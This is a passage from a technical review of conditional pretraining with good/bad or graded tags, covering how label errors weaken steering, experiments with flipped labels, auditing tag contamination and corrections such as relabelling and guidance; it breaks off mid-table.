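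Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023) did compare output under different tags in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*. They divided 296 million English–German sentence pairs into ten equal bins by an automatic quality score, and trained a model with the bin number attached to the source sentence. Requesting a higher level produced better translations. For the sentence "Needless to say, it was chaos", level 0 gave a German sentence about a very nice day, level 5 mentioned the chaos but dropped the opening phrase, and level 9 was nearly perfect. Professional raters gave translations under the top tag an average error score of 1.43, compared with 1.81 for those from a model trained without tags.

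Their scorer had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgements of single sentences in a 2023 benchmark. If that held for the training data and the errors were normally distributed, the gap in human-judged quality between the top and bottom of ten bins would be 2.2 standard deviations, instead of the 3.5 expected from a perfect scorer. Nobody has checked this, because the human raters saw only the top level.

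Ramnath and colleagues compared 3, 4 and 5 bins, and 4 did slightly better than the others in all three languages. Tomani and colleagues tried 2 to 20 bins and found that most of the gain came between 2 and 5. However, they used a different version of their model, which generates the translation first and then predicts its quality bin, so their comparison provides little evidence about how closely output follows a requested level.

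Putting the same number of examples in each bin mattered in both projects. When Ramnath and colleagues instead divided the range of scores into equal intervals, some bins were nearly empty and the lowest ones added no useful signal. Tomani and colleagues found in early tests that bins with unequal numbers of examples biased the model towards the most common label.

### Graded attributes in chat models

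*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied graded tags to chat models at Nvidia so that users could choose the attributes of a response, such as its helpfulness or humour, when running the model. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes how developers train a scorer on human ratings of several attributes, use it to label a large set of conversations, and then fine-tune a language model to produce each response from the prompt and that response's attribute levels.

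*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected new ratings from 0 to 4 for five attributes. It measured agreement between annotators using a statistic that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-level difference counts 16 times as much as a one-level difference. This statistic suits graded tags, where a one-level mistake does little harm. After clearer instructions and heavy filtering, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity.

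Such figures can be converted into the factor ρ if two annotators make independent errors of the same size, because the correlation between their ratings is then about the square of each one's correlation with the true value. An agreement of 0.79 implies ρ = 0.89, and 0.43 implies 0.65. By this estimate, a set of tags based on one person's coherence ratings would lose about a third of its gap. Averaging several annotators would reduce the loss. However, Wang and colleagues discarded about half of all annotations, partly because they disagreed with others, so the figures may overstate how well annotators usually agree. Coherence was also hard to grade because most responses were highly coherent, with an average of 3.6 out of 4.

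Wang and colleagues point out that the original SteerLM has no step that makes responses match the levels requested. Their successor, SteerLM 2.0, adds one. It uses Bayes' rule to define the ideal model:

P(response | levels, prompt) ∝ P(levels | response, prompt) × P(response | prompt)

The scorer supplies the first factor. Because it outputs a single number, Wang and colleagues use a Beta distribution to spread that number over neighbouring levels, and they match the distribution's width to the training data. For a response that scores 3, the standard deviation is about 0.35 levels. The method thus models confusion between adjacent bins. It then samples ten responses to each prompt and trains the language model towards the ones most likely to have the requested levels.

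This corrects a model that has failed to learn its tags, but it can't correct the scorer. If the scorer overrates a kind of response, the ideal model defined by this formula will produce that kind of response when asked for a high level. On MT Bench, a test of multi-part instructions graded by GPT-4, the score rose from 8.17 to 8.28 after two rounds. Wang and colleagues sampled with one combination of levels: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Their results therefore don't show whether a request for a helpfulness of 2 produces a response that deserves a 2.

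There is little evidence from other work. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared numeric levels with written feedback, using its own version of SteerLM for the numeric levels. The model with numeric levels drifted far from its starting model and its text had very high perplexity, while the model with written feedback stayed close to its starting model. This version of SteerLM differed from the original in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that numeric levels cause drift.

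*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) comes closer to providing the missing measurement. It uses 1,500 queries to test how accurately models can adjust five attributes, including anger and formality, and its metrics include the average error and the spread of the results. It steers the models through prompt wording or edits to their internal activity, but the same metrics would work for reward tokens.

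In the most recent work on conditional training, Castillo and colleagues mark each feature as present, absent or unspecified, so there are no adjacent levels to confuse. They count a feature as present if its detector is active anywhere in a segment of 128 tokens, however weakly. A passing mention therefore gets the same mark as a main topic, and a slightly oversensitive detector marks an absent feature as present, where a graded scale would have recorded a small error.

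## Experiments that make labels unreliable on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors by corrupting labels at a known rate, training a model on them, and comparing it with a model trained on the original labels. They have done this with image generators that draw a requested class of picture. The closest experiments on language models each cover only part of the question.

### Image generators trained on flipped labels

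In *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018), Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues trained image generators on handwritten digits and small colour photographs after switching a random share of the labels to other classes. They had each generator produce particular digits and checked the results with a separate classifier trained on correct labels. An ordinary generator produced the wrong digit much more often than a version that corrected for the label errors.

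The corrected version drew the right digit 99.4% of the time even when half the training labels were wrong. During its training, the researchers flipped the labels on the generator's own pictures at the same rate as in the real data, and a second network compared the two sets. The generator could match the real data only by drawing the right digits and letting the flips produce the wrong labels. This works because random flips mix the classes without erasing the difference between them, as the mixture formula assumes. According to a theorem in the same paper, with two labels and a flip rate of ε, the flips shrink the total variation distance between the real and the generated labelled data to no less than 1 − 2ε times its original size.

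On the colour photographs, the ordinary generator's pictures also scored lower for quality than the corrected version's. If label errors only mixed the classes, as the formula assumes, some pictures would show the wrong thing but their quality wouldn't drop. Label errors can therefore do damage that the formula leaves out.

Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, work out when a wrong label matters during generation. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture step by step. If it was trained on partly wrong labels, at each step it averages the predictions for each class, weighted by the probability that the class is the true one given the label and the picture so far. If 20% of the examples under a label belong to another class, the weights are close to 80% and 20% while the picture is almost pure noise, and they move towards a single class as the picture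 takes shape. A language model trained with a tag that is sometimes wrong should behave similarly, because the tag sets the starting probabilities and the text then settles which class applies.

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) applies the mixture formula to attackers who control some of the training data. It first covers relabelling one class as another, then any pattern of relabelling across several classes. It separates the *total contamination* of a class from its *contamination profile*, which records where the wrong examples came from. The profile matters only when there are more than two tags, since with two, all the wrong examples under one tag come from the other. With five reward tokens, for example, it distinguishes confusion between adjacent bins from an attack that moves the worst texts into the top bin.

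### Tags that are right only some of the time

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) varied the reliability of tags in a language model's training data. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as a tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra". The two tags were random six-character strings, so neither had a meaning before training.

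In the first stage, the model trained on definitions mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, a question about what xyz did had the answer "queen".

In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and saw no questions. The researchers then tested it on questions about the new people. It answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded treating the tags differently. The first stage had changed how strongly the model absorbed new statements, which the researchers call *implicit meta-learning*.

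They then made the tags less reliable. In the first stage, a share α of the definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, and the same share of those with the unreliable tag disagreed. In the terms used here, each tag has a contamination rate of 1 − α, so the retained share is

1 − (1 − α) − (1 − α) = 2α − 1

The quantity 2α − 1 is 0 at α = 0.5, 0.9 at α = 0.95 and 1 at α = 1. The model treated the tags the same at α = 0.5 and more differently as α increased.

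Both findings agree with the formula, but they are weak evidence for it, because any learner should ignore a tag that carries no information, and almost any learner should use a tag more when it is more reliable. The formula's distinctive prediction is a straight line between those points. The researchers plot the sweep as a curve but state no values, so it doesn't settle whether the relationship is a straight line.

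Even an ideal learner might not produce a straight line on this test. Suppose it assigns a new definition probability α after the reliable tag and 1 − α after the unreliable one. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, the acceptance rates for the two tags differ by 2α − 1. If it always gives its most likely answer, the difference jumps from 0 to 1 when α passes 0.5, because it then accepts every definition with the reliable tag and none with the unreliable one.

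At α = 0.95, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions showed whether each alias was defined correctly. If pretraining with good and bad tags works the same way, the model will mostly treat the few wrongly tagged documents according to their tags.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also report a result they can't explain. When they asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The effect also depended on scale, and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. Most importantly, they used the model's answers to questions to measure how strongly it absorbs new statements, and did not measure the steerability gap.

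### Random flips in a filter

Rathi and Radford, whose filter removes medical text token by token, tested random errors directly. They took the keep-or-remove decisions of their best classifier and flipped each one with probability r. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time. A final decision is wrong if the classifier made a mistake and no flip undid it, or if the classifier was right and a flip spoiled it:

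error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%, not to 21%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. In general, flipping a fraction r of the decisions multiplies 1 minus twice the error rate, which starts at 0.78, by (1 − 2r).

At each noise level, they trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. They measured the damage as a change in *compute slowdown*, the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. A larger slowdown means a more effective filter. Without added flips, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) had a slowdown of more than 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering.

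Random flips made the filter much less effective. The first small increases in the error rate did the most harm, and each further increase did less. The paper describes the trend as a power law but doesn't state an exponent. For a rough sense of scale, the filter was about ten times less effective in another of the paper's experiments, where filtering started only 40% of the way through training and all the earlier medical text got through.

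### Why deletion and tagging respond differently

The table applies the same flips to a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 documents, of which 10,000 are bad.

| Flip rate | Bad documents that escape deletion | Good documents deleted | Retained share with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 900 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 500 | 4,500 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 18,000 | 0.28 |

Without a prompt, an ideal model trained on the filtered corpus would write the same mixture of good and bad documents as an ideal tagged model under the good tag, even though the two models have learned to do different things. At a 5% flip rate, 0.58% of the documents would be bad in both cases.

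The tagged model trains on all 10,000 bad documents whatever the flip rate, so it learns to write bad text well, and the tags affect only how often it does so. The filter is meant to keep the filtered model ignorant of bad text, so that model learns about it only from the documents that escape. With unlimited data, even a tiny leak would defeat the filter, because the model would eventually learn to continue medical text correctly from the small share that escaped. Filtering works in practice because real models need many examples to learn this, and a small leak gives them too few.

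This probably explains the steep damage at low error rates. If a model's skill depends on the number of examples to some power, the effect of a larger leak depends on the ratio by which it grows. Raising the leak from 1% to 2% of the bad text doubles the model's examples, while raising it from 20% to 21% adds only a twentieth. In a balanced corpus, the steerability gap shrinks by 2% of its original size with each extra percentage point of flipped labels. When bad text is rare, the gap also shrinks fastest at first, but this is because mislabeled good documents quickly make up much of the text under the bad tag.

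### Making a weak classifier useful

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers its threshold so that it flags almost anything suspicious. In their case, the filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with much of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn enough from the rest. In their experiments, more aggressive filtering made models worse in all areas, but with enough scale it also brought them closer to the best available trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge.

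That test used their best classifier at several thresholds, so the claim about poor classifiers is partly an extrapolation. A lower threshold also can't fix random flips. It helps when most missed tokens score just below the original threshold, but a flip made after scoring can affect a token with any score.

They tested weaker classifiers in other ways:

- They compared six classifiers, each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens, and found that the more accurate ones made better filters. Since the amount of deleted text was the same each time, the difference came from which tokens the classifiers chose.
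- They trained a token classifier on labels that covered whole sentences or documents. The resulting filter was only slightly worse than one based on token labels.
- They used a small, weak classifier to label training data for a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed its teacher when it labelled tokens, but not when it labelled documents.

The last result shows that a classifier can sometimes learn a better rule than its noisy labels contain. A model trained to generate text is less able to do this. The classifier has to pick one answer for each token, so it can follow the majority and ignore scattered mistakes. The generator learns how often each kind of text appears under a tag, and mislabeled text counts toward that frequency.

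For a two-tag model, setting a stricter threshold for the good tag, as Korbak and colleagues did, is equivalent to lowering the deletion threshold. Less bad text gets the good tag, and less harmless text is lost than with deletion, because harmless text that gets the bad tag stays in the training data.

### Metadata as tags

Several projects have put facts about a document, such as its source or topic, before its text during pretraining. These projects help show what makes a tag informative, although they did not make tags wrong on purpose.

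Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched a standard model's benchmark average with a third less data. Replacing each domain with its own random string gave the same average, 56.7, compared with 55.7 for standard training on the same amount of data. Documents from one site still shared a tag, and consistent renaming preserves all the information that a tag carries about the text, whereas a wrong tag destroys some of it.

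In another test, they kept only the most common domains, which covered 42% of the text, and marked the others "unknown". The average was 56.4, so most of the benefit remained. In the mixture account, missing tags are less harmful than wrong ones because documents marked "unknown" don't contaminate any named tag. But with one training run per setting, a difference of 0.3 points may be noise.

Gao and colleagues also used the domains to steer their model. Starting prompts with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic, according to the same scorer that Korbak and colleagues used. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with neither. Few experiments measure both a favourable and an unfavourable tag on the same model, though this one measured correct answers, not toxicity.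 The result with the unfavourable tag was again closer to the model's ordinary output.

Scores for quality had less effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Full web addresses let a model match the standard benchmark average after 60 billion tokens, but quality scores and labels for topic and format didn't speed up training. They then tested whether each kind of tag could steer the output. GPT-4o graded continuations of 50 prompts per subject from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness and relevance. The table gives the averages when they amplified the tag's effect during generation:

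| Subject and tag | Model trained with this kind of tag | Standard model given the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Health, web address | 8.70 | 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 9.07 | 7.66 |
| Health, quality score of 5 | 8.69 | 8.09 |
| History, web address | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| History, topic and format | 7.15 | 6.04 |
| History, quality score of 5 | 6.45 | 7.04 |

Topic and format tags steered best in both subjects, even though they hadn't helped training. The quality tag gave mixed results, and for history the model trained without quality scores did better. Without amplification, the tags made little difference to the grades. The researchers requested only the highest quality score, so they didn't measure how much the grades would differ between requests for high and low scores.

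Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) complicated the finding about training speed in a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*. They used the same quality scores but kept the decimals instead of rounding to 3, 4 or 5. With the finer scores, training matched the standard result after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Rounding had therefore discarded useful information, as sorting reward scores into too few bins does.

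They conclude that fine detail makes metadata helpful. However, their coarse topic and format labels gave no benefit, even though they had 576 combinations, many more than the number of quality score values. The number of possible tags therefore can't be the whole explanation. A topic is usually obvious after a sentence or two, so a topic tag adds little, while quality may take longer to recognise.

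The corpus contained only documents that scored at least 3 out of 5 for educational value. Neither project tagged truly poor text, so the weak effect of quality scores in those experiments doesn't imply that good and bad tags would also have a weak effect. None of the three projects gave documents another document's address or score. Doing so for a known share of documents would have tested the effect of label errors with little extra work.

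### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above flips good and bad tags at random during pretraining and compares what the model writes under each tag. Such an experiment would be fairly simple because it doesn't require perfect labels. A researcher could tag a corpus with an ordinary classifier and then flip a random share of the tags. The flips don't depend on the text, so the mixture formula applies to them exactly, with the classifier's original tags in place of the true labels. This holds even if the classifier's own mistakes depend on the text.

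The classifier's bad tag should cover 50% of one corpus, 10% of a second and 1% of a third. The researcher should set these shares by sampling different numbers of good and bad documents, because moving the classifier's threshold would also change what the tags mean. Randomly flipping 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the tags would cover the useful range. At 50% the tags are random, so any remaining gap between the effects of good and bad tags would mean the experiment has a fault. Each document should have one tag and appear once, so that the model can't memorise individual mistakes.

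Two further runs should flip the same number of tags in one direction only. The table gives some predictions, assuming that the model trained without flips writes toxic passages 2% of the time under the good tag and 32% under the bad one:

| Share tagged bad before flips | Tags flipped | Toxic, good tag | Toxic, bad tag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% of all tags | 8.0% | 26.0% | 18.0 |
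| 10% | 20% of all tags | 2.8% | 11.2% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 documents, all from bad to good | 2.3% | 32.0% | 29.7 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 documents, all from good to bad | 2.0% | 29.3% | 27.3 |
| 1% | 20% of all tags | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.1 |

Models with about 124 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters would connect the results to the earlier work. In the 1% corpus, a small model might see too little bad text to learn the difference between the tags, so the researcher should track the gap during training and check that it has stopped growing. Three runs per setting would show how much the gap varies by chance.

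**Measurement.** The researcher should sample under both tags, without a prompt and without excluding unlikely words. With 10,000 passages per tag, the standard error of the smallest gap in the table would be about 0.2 points, small enough to distinguish that gap clearly from zero. Human raters and a classifier not used for the tagging should judge the passages with the model's identity hidden. A judge's mistakes don't change the retained share if the judge applies the same standard to every passage, because they then affect the gap with and without flips in the same proportion. The researcher should also measure fluency, since label errors made pictures worse in the image experiments.

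**Results that would contradict the mixture account.** A smaller gap than predicted would be ambiguous in a small model, because the model may not have finished learning. If the gap were still too small in larger models trained on more data, the account would be wrong about what training converges to. A gap that stayed well above the prediction, such as 27 points instead of 18 in the first row, would also count against the account, because it would mean the model had discounted the wrong tags instead of reproducing them.

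Flipping labels in only one direction provides a stricter check. Moving bad documents under the good tag should change only the good tag's output, and the reverse flip should change only the bad tag's. The retained share should be the same for every property of the text, including toxicity and length. Scores under the good tag should fall because a few passages are thoroughly bad, not because all of them are slightly worse.

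## How to measure tag errors in a corpus and recover control

Someone who already has a tagged corpus can measure its errors by having people read part of it. The steps go in this order:

1. Write down what counts as bad and how to settle disagreements.
2. Draw one random sample from the texts tagged good and another from those tagged bad. People label both without seeing the tags.
3. Calculate each tag's contamination rate, with a confidence interval.
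4. Predict the retained share, 1 − η_g − η_b, and what the model should write under each tag.
5. Generate text under both tags, and score it with people or with a classifier that took no part in the tagging.

The first step limits how precise all the others can be. Two readers who disagree on 15% of their judgements, as Stranisci and colleagues' students did, can't establish that a tag is 99.95% clean. A written rule with examples helps, and so does having a third reader judge every text that only one of the first two calls bad.

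### How many texts to read

Sampling each tag separately takes fewer readings to reach the same precision because one tag is usually rare. Suppose a developer can read 1,000 comments from a large set whose tags have the same error rates as Dhara and Sheth's classifier. A random sample would include only about 79 comments tagged bad, and the estimated retained share of 0.59 would have a 95% margin of error of ±0.11. Reading 270 comments tagged good and 730 tagged bad narrows the margin to ±0.04. The best split makes the number of readings for each tag proportional to √(η(1 − η)), where η is that tag's error rate, so a pilot sample of each tag is enough to plan the split.

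Showing that the good tag is very clean takes much more reading. If a share η_g of the texts tagged good are bad, the chance of finding none in n random texts is (1 − η_g)^n. For η_g = 0.05%, this chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 5,990

If the developer checks n texts and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on contamination is about 3/n. Showing that contamination is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 texts without an error, or 50 hours of reading at 30 seconds per text. If the sample contains one error, the same limit requires about 9,500 texts, and with two errors it requires about 12,600.

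A tag can be clean enough and still fail the zero-error test. If the true rate is 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, a sample of 6,000 texts will include at least one error 45% of the time. A larger sample that allows for an error or two is less likely to fail such a tag. The developer should choose the sample size in advance, because adding texts until the tag passes makes the 95% figure false.

Checking the bad tag requires reading fewer texts. If 84% of a sample of 400 texts tagged bad are actually good, the margin of error is under 4 points, and the retained share is between about 0.12 and 0.20.

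### Letting a model do some of the reading

A language model can label far more texts than people can, but its own mistakes bias the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a smaller set of texts that people have also labelled. Suppose the judge flags a share s of truly bad texts and a share a of truly good ones. If it flags a share f of a sample, then f = s × (share bad) + a × (1 − share bad), and so

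share bad = (f − a) / (s − a)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A judge that flags 90% of bad texts and 2% of good ones might flag 2.5% of the texts tagged good. The corrected contamination rate is then (2.5 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.57%, less than a quarter of the uncorrected 2.5%.

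The correction adds uncertainty because s and a are also estimates. If the 2% came from 500 good texts, the margin on the 0.57% is about 1.4 points, which makes the estimate useless. To cut the margin to 0.05 points, people would have to label nearly 390,000 good texts for the calibration. For a very clean good tag, having people read the 6,000 texts takes less work. A judge is more useful for the bad tag, where a margin of a few points is acceptable. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten texts of each class first, then putting the remaining effort into the class that contributes more to the uncertainty.

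*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the calibration set is small. The calibration texts should also come from the tag under study. If the bad texts under the good tag are mostly veiled insults, a judge that catches 90% of ordinary abuse will catch a smaller share of them.

### Estimating the errors from the tags alone

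Researchers have also tried to estimate flip rates with no human labels. The most recent method, from September 2026, is that of de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. The matrix in the title lists the probability of each observed label for each true class. With two tags, the simpler version of their method works like this:

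1. Split the corpus in half, and use the first half to train a classifier to predict which texts carry the bad tag.
2. Rank the second half by the classifier's score. Among the top-scoring groups above some minimum size, find the one in which the largest share of texts carry the bad tag.
3. Treat this whole group as truly bad. If 95% of it carries the bad tag, the flip rate for bad texts is about 5%.
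4. Do the same for the good tag.

The method makes three assumptions. Tag errors must depend only on a text's true class, not on its content. Each tag must be more likely on texts of its own class than on texts of the other. And for each class, there must be a group of texts that almost all belong to it. The bound on the method's error grows with the share of wrong texts in the group and shrinks as the group gets larger, so the group size is a compromise. In tests on images of letters and digits, the method's errors kept falling as data increased, while those of an older method levelled off.

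Blanchard and colleagues explain that an assumption about pure groups is necessary because the same two sets of tagged texts could come from very different classes with many errors or from similar classes with few errors. They assume that neither class contains a hidden share of the other, which selects the explanation with the most errors. If a tenth of truly bad documents read exactly like good ones, this approach counts them as tag errors. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) extends the problem to any number of mixed distributions, as with reward tokens.

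The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy in a tagged corpus. De Juan and colleagues note that it has worked in practice even when errors vary between items. But if a classifier assigned the tags, each tag is a fixed function of the text, which a second classifier could learn perfectly. If it did, every text in the top group would carry the expected tag, and the estimated flip rate would be zero. The method can therefore detect a fault that scrambled tags after scoring, but it can miss all of the first classifier's mistakes.

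Rare bad text causes another problem because, according to the paper, class imbalance may reduce accuracy. The minimum group size in the main experiments was 1/200 of the data, which is 500 documents in a corpus of 100,000. If 1% of that corpus is bad, half of the corpus contains about 500 truly bad documents, so the group would have to contain all of them and nothing else.

Small errors in the flip rates also matter more when bad text is rare. The base rate can be calculated from the share tagged bad, using the same correction as for a judge. With 5.9% tagged bad and flip rates of 5%, the base rate is (0.059 − 0.05)/0.90, or 1%. If the flip rate for good texts is estimated at 5.5% instead, the estimated base rate drops to 0.4% and the estimated retained share drops from 0.16 to 0.07. An audit of the bad tag avoids this problem because it measures contamination directly.

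### Comparing the prediction with the model

The audit gives a second prediction that doesn't depend on the mixture formula. An ideal model writes like the documents under each tag, and the audit samples those documents at random. The difference in average toxicity between the two samples therefore predicts the gap between the model's outputs under the two tags, even if the errors depend on the text. If this difference is much larger than the retained share implies, most of the wrong tags are on borderline texts.

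The developer then generates text under each tag, first without a prompt and then after openings typical of bad text. A judge's mistakes do less harm to this comparison than to a single rate. If the judge makes them equally often under both tags, its false alarms cancel and

measured gap = (s − a) × true gap

With the judge above, a true gap of 21 points is measured as 18.5, and dividing by 0.88 recovers the true gap. The cancellation fails if the good tag's bad outputs are subtler than the bad tag's, because s is then lower under the good tag. Calibrating on output from both tags would show this difference in s. But when the judge is poor, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* finds that such checks can show that a comparison is unreliable but can't fully correct it.

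| Sign | Likely cause | Check | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, but clean text under the good tag | Good texts under the bad tag | Audit the bad tag | Relabel the bad tag |
| Mostly clean text under the good tag, with a few severe passages | Bad texts under the good tag | Score the corpus again and compare with the stored tags, then audit the good tag | Repair the fault, or set a stricter cutoff for the good tag |
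| Clean text without a prompt, bad text after a bad opening | Bad texts under the good tag, or leakage between tags inside the model | Try openings of increasing strength | Fewer misses, or steering during generation |
| A wide gap according to the tagging classifier, but not according to people | Blind spots in the classifier | Have people label texts and output from both tags | A better scorer |
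| A smaller gap than the audit predicts | Too little training, or an inaccurate judge | See whether the gap is still growing | More training, or a better judge |

Each sign has more than one possible cause. Leakage can make a model fail after bad openings even when all its tags are right. If the good tag passes a large audit and the model still fails, more relabelling is unlikely to help.

### Relabelling the rarer tag

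When bad text is rare, the repair that takes the least work is to check only the texts tagged bad. In the hypothetical corpus of 100,000 documents with a 1% base rate and a 5% flip rate, 5,900 documents carry the bad tag, and 4,950 of them are good. Checking those 5,900 documents, less than 6% of the corpus, and correcting the wrong tags would raise the retained share from 0.16 to more than 0.99.

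Even 6% of a web-scale corpus is too much for people to read, but a slower and more accurate model could check it. Suppose this second checker is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first. It moves 4,702 good documents to the good tag, leaves 248 under the bad tag, and wrongly moves about 48 bad ones. The retained share rises to 0.78, but contamination under the good tag nearly doubles, from 0.05% to 0.10%. Removing the bad tag from these documents without giving them the good one avoids that increase.

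Relabelling the documents tagged bad doesn't find the 50 bad documents tagged good. Finding those means searching 94,100 documents, so a developer who worries mainly about rare severe outputs should start with the scorer's cutoff.

### Two cutoffs, with untagged text between them

A single cutoff forces a choice between misses and false alarms. With two cutoffs, a text gets the good tag only if its score is very safe and the bad tag only if its score is clearly bad, and everything between them stays untagged. Suppose the scores in the same corpus fall into three bands:

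| Score | Truly good | Truly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 94,050 | 50 |
| Doubtful | 4,851 | 450 |
| Clearly bad | 99 | 500 |

The developer can then tag the corpus in three ways:

| Rule | Bad text under good tag | Good text under bad tag | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful texts get the bad tag | 0.05% | 84% | 0.16 |
| Doubtful texts get the good tag | 0.50% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Doubtful texts stay untagged | 0.05% | 17% | 0.83 |

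The third rule combines the first rule's cleaner good tag with the second's wider gap. It leaves about 5% of the corpus untagged, but the model still learns language from that text. Korbak and colleagues also left 1% of their text untagged, but they chose it at random, so it doesn't test this rule.

Leaving texts untagged helps only if the errors are close to the cutoff. In the earlier example with evenly spread quality, where each score was off by up to 0.2, a tenth of the tags were wrong. Leaving the 20% of texts nearest the cutoff untagged would cut this to 3% of the remaining tags, and leaving 40% untagged would remove the errors completely. Neither step would remove random flips, or insults that the scorer confidently rates as safe. The bad tag would also come to mean blatant abuse, so steering away from it would do less to prevent subtle abuse.

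### Subtracting the bad tag

The remaining remedies act during generation. If the contamination rates are known, the two noisy distributions contain enough information to recover the clean one. Write G for the distribution under the good tag and B for the one under the bad tag:

G = (1 − η_g) P_good + η_g P_bad

B = η_b P_good + (1 − η_b) P_bad

Multiply the first equation by (1 − η_b) and the second by η_g, then subtract. The P_bad terms cancel, and P_good is left with the factor (1 − η_g)(1 − η_b) − η_g η_b, which equals 1 − η_g − η_b. Hence

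P_good = ((1 − η_b) G − η_g B) / (1 − η_g − η_b)

The formula is equivalent to G + w(G − B), with w = η_g / (1 − η_g − η_b). It starts from the good tag and moves a little further away from the bad one. With contamination rates of η_g = 10% and η_b = 20%, w is 1/7. In the earlier example, those rates gave toxic output 5% of the time under the good tag and 26% under the bad one. The correction gives 5 − 21/7 = 2%, which is the rate for perfect tags.

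The formula applies to whole texts, and a model writes one token at a time. To apply it exactly, the program has to keep track of how probable the entire text so far is under each tag, because the correct w changes as the text develops:

w = η_g B(text so far) / ((1 − η_b) G(text so far) − η_g B(text so far))

In the 1% corpus with a 5% flip rate, w starts at 0.003 and rises to 0.54 after an opening that is 1,000 times more likely in bad text. A fixed weight would barely correct the model after such openings, where it most needs correcting. The exact version runs the model twice per token, and it becomes fragile after very bad openings because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the estimate of η_g is too high, some probabilities come out negative.

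In practice, developers usually apply a similar correction to logarithms of probabilities, a method called *classifier-free guidance*. Fan and colleagues used it to amplify their topic and web-address tags. Their version adds γ times the difference between the tagged and untagged log-probabilities to the untagged one, and a γ above 1 exaggerates the tag. With a good and a bad tag, the equivalent is

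log G + w(log G − log B), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

This multiplies each probability by a power of the ratio G/B, whereas the exact formula subtracts. The two nearly agree for words that are about equally likely under both tags, but not for words that occur only in bad text. With contamination rates of 10% and 20%, such a word is eight times as likely under the bad tag. The exact formula reduces its probability to zero, while guidance with the same w of 1/7 only multiplies it by (1/8)^(1/7), or 0.74, before rescaling.

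Stronger guidance would make the bad word less likely but distort the rest of the text. To cut the word's probability by 90%, w would have to be about 1.1. The probability of words that occur only in good text would then be multiplied by 5.3, when the exact correction would multiply it by 1.1. Fan and colleagues note that the output of guidance is no longer a faithful probability distribution. With a tag for fashion blogs and γ = 4, their model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". They chose γ = 1.5 after a search.

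Guidance is the easiest remedy to try because it needs no retraining, but its strength has to be chosen by testing the output rather than from the formula. Training can also correct for label errors. Kaneko and colleagues built the error matrix into the training of their image generators, which then learned the clean classes from noisy labels.

### A marker only for unsafe text

Maini and colleagues don't use a good tag. They insert a warning marker only in text that their classifiers label unsafe, at a random 5% of positions. The model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so the probability it gives to the marker is a running estimate of how unsafe the text is.

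Safe Beam Search uses this estimate. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with several likely tokens, and retains the most probable results. The safe version first discards the half of these candidates most likely to have the marker as their next token, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

Random label errors compress the marker probabilities without changing their order. For an ideal model, before it takes account of any earlier markers,

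P(marker next | text) = 0.05 × (ε + (1 − 2ε) × P(bad | text))

| Probability that the text is bad | Marker probability, correct labels | Marker probability, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|
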